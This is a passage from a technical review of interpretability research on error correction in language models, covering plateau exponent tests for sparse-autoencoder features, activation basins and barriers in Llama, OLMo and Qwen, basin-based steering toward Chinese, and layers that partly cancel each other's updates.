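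The measured exponents for the true features were between 3 and 3.4, and were highest with the largest number of features. The exponent for random directions was 2. In one example with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3 along two single features, 4.7 along their even mixture and 5.9 along a random direction.

Slightly wrong directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, gave lower exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, close to the value for contrastive directions in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore regard 2.3 as a probable lower bound for the model's real features. This seems plausible, but they rightly put little weight on the exact numbers, since the network is so unlike a transformer.

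This network is also an odd example of error correction. Its features normally have a strength of 1, so a push of length 4 is far stronger than any feature it has to handle. The noise in the input has a typical length of √(0.03 × 8,192), or about 16, well beyond the 5.9 at which a random push ends the plateau. The results therefore confirm that the test can detect true features, but they don't show that a plateau wide enough to absorb ordinary noise would have a similar exponent.

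It remains open whether training would lead networks with more than one hidden layer to develop error-correction layers. *Compressed computation under L4 loss is likely computation in superposition* (2026) describes a trained network in which 50 neurons compute a ReLU for each of 100 features, with each feature using five to seven neurons, but that network has only one hidden layer.

### Why SAE latents can pass this test and fail the earlier one

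The SAE result does not necessarily contradict *Finding features in transformers*, in which SAE directions behaved much like random ones. That experiment measured how far one has to push along a direction to leave the plateau, whereas the exponent test divides this distance out by rescaling each axis. Suppose two latents each end the plateau at 60 degrees, as a random direction does, and their exponent is 2.28. An even mixture of the two then ends it at about 65 degrees. These latents would look like random directions in the earlier test but would count as privileged in the exponent test.

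The choice of latents also differed. The March experiment mainly used the latents most active on each prompt, whereas the June experiment used the same 33 latents for every prompt, all of them very active across ordinary text. These 33 are only 0.2 percent of the dictionary and may be more reliable than the rest, so the exponent of a typical latent is still unknown.

So the two results are compatible, but together they don't make a strong case for SAEs. Error correction should also make features more sensitive than random directions. In the example with 20,000 features and p = 3, a random push has to go 19 percent further than a push along a single feature. The March experiment could easily have missed a difference that small if latents vary widely in sensitivity. On the favourable interpretation, then, the most active latents are real features but only slightly more sensitive than random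 directions.

Vaintrob's *In search of natural features* (2026) counts the exponent result among the first really strong evidence that SAE features are natural to the model. That seems too strong a claim to base on 33 latents from one layer, but the result weakens the March conclusion that SAEs don't find the features the model computes with.

### Other ways to get an exponent above 2

Directions that each mix several features can also produce a high exponent. Suppose d₁ is an even mixture of k features and d₂ is an even mixture of k different ones. Each feature then receives 1/√k of the push along its direction. This multiplies both terms of the model by k^(1 − p/2), so the shape of the boundary and the fitted exponent stay the same. The direction from English to Mandarin could therefore combine several features and still have the same exponent as a single feature, as long as the direction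 paired with it contains none of them.

Random directions have an exponent of 2 because each contains a little of almost every feature, so mixing two of them gives another direction of the same kind. The exponent therefore mostly measures whether two directions act through different features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the curve to the median response over their prompts, which could also raise the exponent. Suppose each of two directions affects a random 60 percent of prompts, and every individual prompt has an exponent of 2. Along a single direction, the median prompt responds fully. Along an even mixture of the two, 36 percent of prompts respond to both directions, 48 percent to only one and 16 percent to neither. The median prompt now responds to only one direction, which receives 71 percent of the push, so the push has to be 41 percent longer to have the same effect. The fit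 would then give an exponent far above 2.

Real prompts probably differ less sharply. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that much of the variation between prompts is common to all directions, which would reduce the problem. But the controls don't rule out this problem, because contrastive directions are more likely than random ones to matter only for some prompts. Fitting the exponent separately for each prompt would be a simple check.

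Plateaus could also come from general robustness, or from later layers moving stray activations back toward the curved surface where real ones lie. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that candidate features would still differ from controls under either explanation, so the model would still respond differently to the candidates.

There could be another reason why mixtures have to be pushed further than single directions before the model responds. A push from English toward French leads to activations that real text also produces, as does a push toward Haskell. There may be no such activations halfway between the two directions. If the model responds mainly when an activation enters a region where activations from real text lie, the mixture would have to go further even without error correction for individual features.

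This explanation works less well for concepts that combine naturally. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma toward poverty and femaleness together, the model wrote about a homeless woman. Comparing exponents for compatible pairs (such as wealth and gender) with those for incompatible pairs (such as French and Haskell) could help distinguish familiar regions from feature-specific error correction.

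### Using the exponent to find features

The test needs only ordinary prompts and a pair of directions, so it can be applied to candidates from any method. Ferreira da Silva later used it on the J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary. He tested 100 pairs of Chinese tokens at layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B and concluded from the exponents that these directions don't align with the model's features. Contrastive directions in the same model did have exponents above 2.

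Because the J-lens otherwise seems to work well, he and Heimersheim now trust both it and their own test somewhat less. The two methods may detect different things. A direction that later layers read linearly, with no threshold, can have an exponent of 2 and still strongly affect the output. An exponent above 2 would then be necessary only for features whose signals the model cleans up.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also hoped to find unknown features by searching for directions with the highest exponent. Their preliminary experiments produced directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. They haven't published the details, but such a search could go wrong by finding mixtures of separate groups of features. Running it on the toy network, whose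 features are already known, would show whether it can recover them.

Vaintrob ran into a similar problem with a different measure of error correction. *In search of natural features* scores a direction by comparing how strongly an MLP layer amplifies it when its signal is large and when it is small. The score is zero if the layer is linear and positive if the layer amplifies strong signals more than weak ones. In a version of GPT-2 small without layer normalisation, SAE directions scored higher on average than real activations, and random activations scored about zero.

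Yet a search for the highest score, started from more than 100,000 tokens, always ended at one of the same four directions, none of which were SAE features. They were associated with the word "the", white space, continuations of words, and abstract nouns. Vaintrob suspects they have more to do with the layer's basic operations than with features in the usual sense, and acknowledges that principal components may explain much of their structure.

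## Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3: basins that attract activations

The exponent test examines the edge of a plateau in a few chosen directions. In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, mapped the space around and between real activations more broadly. They describe a cluster of basins that attract activations, with barriers between them, and they used this description to steer a model from English to Chinese slightly more reliably. Their experiments show convincingly that real activations differ from realistic synthetic ones, but provide much less evidence about whether the basins correspond to separate features.

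### Growth and speed along a circle

Finlayson and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and used Llama 3 8B Instruct for a test of refusals. They rotate an activation at constant length, as in the earlier experiments, but continue all the way round, which traces a circle γ(θ). They pass each point of the circle through a block f of one or more layers, which gives a closed output curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They then measure two quantities at each angle:

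norm growth = ‖η(θ)‖ / ‖γ(θ)‖

speed = ‖dη/dθ‖

Norm growth is the factor by which the block lengthens the activation. Speed is the distance the output moves per unit of angle around the circle. The block spreads neighbouring points further apart where speed is high than where it is low. A basin is a stretch around a local minimum of speed, and a barrier is the peak between two such minima. Finlayson and colleagues also describe basins in norm growth, stretches of low growth with higher growth on both sides.

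Speed is essentially the slope of the response curves in the earlier experiments. Suppose two activations are 80 degrees apart, and measure speed as a multiple of its value on the original circle. If the speed is 0.5 for the first 30 degrees, 4 for the next 20 and 0.5 for the last 30, then 73 percent of the output's movement happens in the middle quarter of the path. Plotting the output's total movement so far against the angle gives the S-shaped curve that Janiak and colleagues found between unlike prompts, where the flat ends are the two basins and the jump between them is the barrier.

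A low speed does not guarantee that a basin is "attracting" in the sense used in dynamical systems, where a basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all end up in the same place. If both speeds in the example were ten times as high, the curve would have the same two basins, but the block would move every pair of neighbouring points further apart. Finlayson and colleagues are mainly interested in relative speeds, so their basins don't show whether later layers shrink a perturbation or only enlarge the distances around it, the same question that arose in GPT-2 Large.

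### Real activations and three imitations

The researchers took real activations from random tokens in FineWeb and the Pile. They compared them with three kinds of synthetic activation:

- Norm-matched activations point in random directions and have realistic lengths.
- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different real activation, which preserves the mean and variance of every coordinate but not the correlations between them.
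- Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, like the random activations in the 2024 experiments on GPT-2.

Norm growth was modest around real activations and higher on both sides. The real activation often sat on a small peak inside this low-growth stretch. The pattern appeared in all three models, except at some early and late layers. Norm-matched activations fell outside any such stretch. Gaussian and shuffled activations fell inside one but generally lacked the small peak.

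Many layers even made synthetic activations shorter. If a block adds an update w to an activation x, the new squared length is

‖x‖² + 2 x·w + ‖w‖²

‖x + w‖² is smaller than ‖x‖² only if the cosine similarity between x and w is below −‖w‖/(2‖x‖). For an update 30 percent as long as x, it has to be below −0.15. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, and an update at right angles to x would make x about 4 percent longer. So the layers' updates point against synthetic activations more than chance can explain.

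A threshold on norm growth is therefore enough to detect most synthetic activations. Finlayson and colleagues report its accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random real activation above a random synthetic one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gaussian activations, which are generally harder to detect, the AUROC at the best layer was 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo.

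Each of these figures is the best of 13 to 15 layers, which makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. The median layer scored 0.83 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.93 in OLMo, and the scores for Qwen and Llama fell to about 0.5 in the last layer tested. Still, the result confirms in larger models that real activations are distinguished by more than their mean and covariance. Like the GPT-2 comparison, it doesn't show which property matters. Real activations might grow more just because their features activate neurons with large outputs, whether or not anything pulls them toward a basin.

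### Barriers between pairs

Real and synthetic activations both lay in low-speed stretches, so speed at a single activation did not distinguish them. Finlayson and colleagues found a difference when they drew a circle through two activations and passed it through several layers. Two real activations usually had a barrier between them, whereas two synthetic ones usually shared a basin.

They tested this on 128 new pairs, scoring each pair by the height of the barrier, or zero if the pair shared a basin.

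| Model | Norm growth, real against Gaussian, best layer | Barriers, real against Gaussian | Barriers, real against shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

This comparison avoids a problem with the OLMo and Qwen2 experiments, where a nearly straight curve could just mean that two activations were close together. Two independent Gaussian activations are as far apart, in average squared distance, as two independent real ones, because that distance depends only on the covariance. So a shorter path is unlikely to explain the missing barriers.

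The low-speed stretches around Gaussian activations seem to contradict Heimersheim and Mendel's finding that random activations in GPT-2 small have no plateau. The discrepancy may arise partly because they pushed each random activation toward another random one. If the two share a basin, the path between them has no barrier, so the output changes at a fairly even rate from the start, without the slow stretch followed by a fast one that a plateau requires.

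That explanation is incomplete, because Giglemiani and colleagues also found that random activations needed a smaller push than real ones to move the output a fixed distance. The number of layers could account for the rest. The GPT-2 perturbations passed through eleven layers, while Finlayson and colleagues measured single layers or short blocks. A difference too small to notice in one layer can become large over eleven. Measuring speed from an early layer to the last, around real and Gaussian activations in the same model, would settle the question.

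### Synthetic activations drift toward natural growth

If basins attract activations, a synthetic activation should become more realistic as it moves through the model. Finlayson and colleagues injected synthetic activations at various layers and tracked how their norms grew. The average growth of 128 injected activations gradually approached that of real ones. Norm-matched activations grew very fast at first, then very little, and then at about the same rate as real activations. In one Llama example, a norm-matched activation entered a low-growth stretch almost immediately, and a shuffled one eventually reached the small peak typical of real activations.

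An earlier experiment on Llama 3.1 8B had a similar result. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, ran the model on a single sentence and replaced its activations with points from a grid covering the plane of the first two principal components. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activations tended to return toward their normal path. After replacements at layer 0, they often ended up far from it, and the effect was even more drastic at layer 31. The researchers tracked recovery in only two of 4,096 dimensions, so an activation could seem to recover while remaining far from its normal state in the other dimensions.

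Dilution could also explain the drift toward natural growth. If every layer adds an update at right angles to the activation and 30 percent as long, the activation doubles in length over 16 layers. The injected vector is still there in full, but it makes up only a quarter of the squared length. The sum might then look realistic because of what the layers added, even if they removed nothing. Synthetic activations shorten at many layers, which is evidence that the layers remove something. Measuring how much of the injected vector remains after each layer would show how much they remove.

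Even complete removal would not mean that the model recovers anything useful, because a synthetic activation has no correct meaning to return to. At most, the drift can show that the layers move the activation to some state resembling those that text produces. Finlayson and colleagues propose that this is why models stay coherent under crude interventions.

### Basins for languages and for refusal

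Finlayson and colleagues looked along directions with a known meaning, because the barriers between random pairs don't show what the basins represent. They averaged Llama's layer-16 activations separately over English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles, then took the differences between the averages. These differences are contrastive directions, although the articles weren't matched in content across languages.

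They then replaced the circle with a two-dimensional sphere whose surface runs toward both Chinese and Greek, and measured how much layers 16 to 19 stretch each small patch. They mapped this stretching around six activations, two each from English, Chinese and Greek. Each map had three low-stretch areas, and the activation lay in the one for its own language. When they moved activations from English toward Chinese with the context removed, the model's top prediction was an English token in the first basin and a Chinese token in the second.

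The English area was the largest, and Chinese and Greek filled the rest. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the model represents languages in a hierarchy that favours English, the main language of its training text. That is plausible, but an area on a two-dimensional map is weak evidence of a region's size in 4,096 dimensions.

The refusal test used the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Along this direction, many activations had a second, shallow basin. Compliant answers lay in one basin and refusals in the other. Moving only the first answer token's activation into the refusal basin made Llama refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?", and the activations of later tokens then also tended to lie in that basin. Later tokens continue the refusal already written, so the basin need not be what holds them there.

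### Steering into the next basin

The language basins led to a practical test of steering, which usually adds the same vector to every activation. That vector may move one activation too far and another not far enough. If steering works by moving activations between basins, it should work better when each activation lands at the bottom of the next basin.

Finlayson and colleagues' adaptive method measures the speed along the path from English toward Chinese. It finds the basin around the current activation, then picks the steering strength that reaches the deepest speed minimum beyond that basin, up to a maximum strength. If there is a second minimum only in the opposite direction, the text is often already Chinese, and the method doesn't steer. If there is none in either direction, which happened in less than 0.5 percent of cases, it uses a fixed strength.

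They compared this with two fixed strengths. One was the difference between the English and Chinese averages, and the other was the strength that gave the fewest non-Chinese predictions on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. They calculated an upper limit by trying different strengths on each token and keeping the best, which requires seeing the results in advance. The table gives the percentage of top predictions in each category for 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb. The remaining predictions were tokens, such as punctuation, that belong to no particular language.

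| Method | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned fixed strength | 17.16 | 18.74 | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Adaptive | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Best strength for each token | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

The adaptive method beat tuned steering on both sets by small but statistically significant margins. The paper's headline figure, a 19 percent reduction in non-Chinese tokens, is the relative change on FineWeb, where the rate fell from 8.18 to 6.61 percent, or 157 fewer non-Chinese predictions out of 10,000. On Wikipedia, the rate fell from 11.18 to 10.55 percent, or 63 fewer non-Chinese predictions, a relative reduction of about 6 percent.

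The last row of the table roughly shows how much the basins explain. On FineWeb, the adaptive method closed 37 percent of the gap between tuned steering and the best possible strength, but on Wikipedia it closed only 9 percent. For about 6 percent of Wikipedia tokens, steering to the bottom of the basin gave a non-Chinese prediction that another strength would have avoided.

Finlayson and colleagues take the larger gain on FineWeb as a sign that basins generalise better to new text than a tuned fixed strength does. This makes sense, since they tuned the strength on Wikipedia. However, both the tuned and the best-possible results were better on FineWeb, so the unfamiliar text was not a harder test.

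Another useful test would compare the adaptive method with a simpler one that also varies the strength for each token. For example, the simpler method could push each activation until its position along the English–Chinese direction matches the Chinese average. This would correct for different starting positions without using information about speed. If it performed as well, adapting the strength to each token would be enough to explain the improvement, without basins.

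Language may be an unusually favourable case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined how activations for opposite behaviours are distributed along the line between their averages. The activations formed two tight, separate groups when a behaviour was easy to steer, but the groups overlapped when it was less steerable. A barrier between overlapping groups would have to lie among activations that the model regularly produces, so there may be no second basin to steer towards.

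### How discrete the basins are

The language and refusal directions came from labelled examples, so the experiments show that barriers can separate known classes but don't offer a way to discover new ones. Finlayson and colleagues hope that unsupervised methods such as MELBO could find basins without data. *In search of natural features* describes a related attempt that kept returning to the same four directions in GPT-2 small, so finding basins this way may not be easy.

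Removing the context was a reasonable simplification, because Shinkle and Heimersheim had traced plateaus to the MLP layers, and the norm-growth profiles looked similar with the context in place. But it limits what we can conclude from the match between basins and predicted languages, which comes from paths where the model can't use earlier words to work out the language. The steering results are more convincing on this point because they are based on predictions on held-out text.

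Activations that share a meaning can lie in different basins. Two random activations from English text usually have a barrier between them, yet each lies in an "English basin" on its own language map, because each map shows a slice through one activation in which only the language changes. Independent on–off features would produce this pattern. If the later layers rounded each feature separately, 20 features would divide the space into about a million cells, one for each combination. A barrier would mark a change in at least one feature, and no single cell would correspond to "English".

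Barriers between random pairs can't confirm this account, because they might equally separate different last tokens or different next-token predictions, as in the OLMo and Qwen2 experiments. Pairs with the same token in different contexts would be more informative. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for those pairs, because activations for the same token in slightly different contexts may lie on a continuous, low-dimensional surface.

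Other work on Llama supports that expectation. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 a series of numbers from a normal distribution and had it continue the series, which requires an implicit estimate of the mean and standard deviation. After enough examples, its activations formed curved surfaces representing these quantities. If later layers pulled the activations on such a surface to the bottoms of separate basins, they would round off the estimates. To keep the estimates accurate, the layers have to preserve differences along the surface, even if they suppress changes away from it.

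### Layers that correct each other

The basins suggest that layers cancel some changes to activations, but the maps don't show which layer cancels which change. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for cancellation while models processed ordinary text, without perturbing them. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous one had added. Vectors from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

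This pattern was absent from OLMo 7B after 5 percent of training, had appeared by 21 percent, and then grew stronger. The MLPs seem to carry out most of the reversal, which fits what Shinkle and Heimersheim found for plateaus. To check that one layer responds to another, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the reversal, while removing it often led the next layer to add some of the missing content instead.

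They also estimated which directions the next layer reverses. If J is its Jacobian and q is a unit direction, a small change along q keeps a share of

1 + qᵀJq

of its size in that direction. In pairs of layers with the reversal, the strongest components of the first layer's contribution clustered around two values of qᵀJq: −1, which leaves nothing along q, and 0.5, which enlarges the component by half. In other pairs, most values were near zero. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. They didn't test this idea directly.

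A layer can give a value of −1 and still preserve the information. For example, a layer that rotated a plane by 90 degrees would give exactly −1 for every direction in that plane without losing anything in it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated exact Jacobians for three models and found that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which describe rotations combined with stretching or shrinking. Llama's early layers were close to pure rotations. Some of the apparent correction might therefore be content moving to a new direction, where it can still affect the output.

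This reversal also can't be the general cause of plateaus. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in the GPT-2 or Phi families, but GPT-2 has clear plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in Phi. Several mechanisms may produce plateaus in newer models.

Research on self-repair raises a similar problem of interpretation. When researchers disable one component of a model, others often seem to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of this effect to individual MLP neurons that normally counteract an attention head and do so less when the head is disabled. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation needs no reaction to damage. Suppose a component adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron always subtracts 30 percent of that, leaving a net gain of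 7. Disabling the component lowers the score by 7 instead of 10, which looks like a repair of 3, but the neuron is still subtracting 30 percent of the component's contribution, which is now zero.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. They changed the signal in one or two key neurons step by step, from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, and measured the effect of 81 directions in later parts of the models. For 68 of them, the effect changed reliably and almost linearly with the signal; 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The evidence covers only one kind of question, apart from a smaller test on GPT-2 small.

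Both papers describe corrections that grow roughly in proportion to the signal. A proportional correction removes the same share of a small perturbation as of a large one, so it can reduce errors without creating a plateau or a barrier. There would be an edge only if the correction weakened at some point. Patrawala and colleagues found that it began to weaken when they amplified a layer's contribution to more than twice its normal size. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levelled off once the signal went past its value for the opposite answer.
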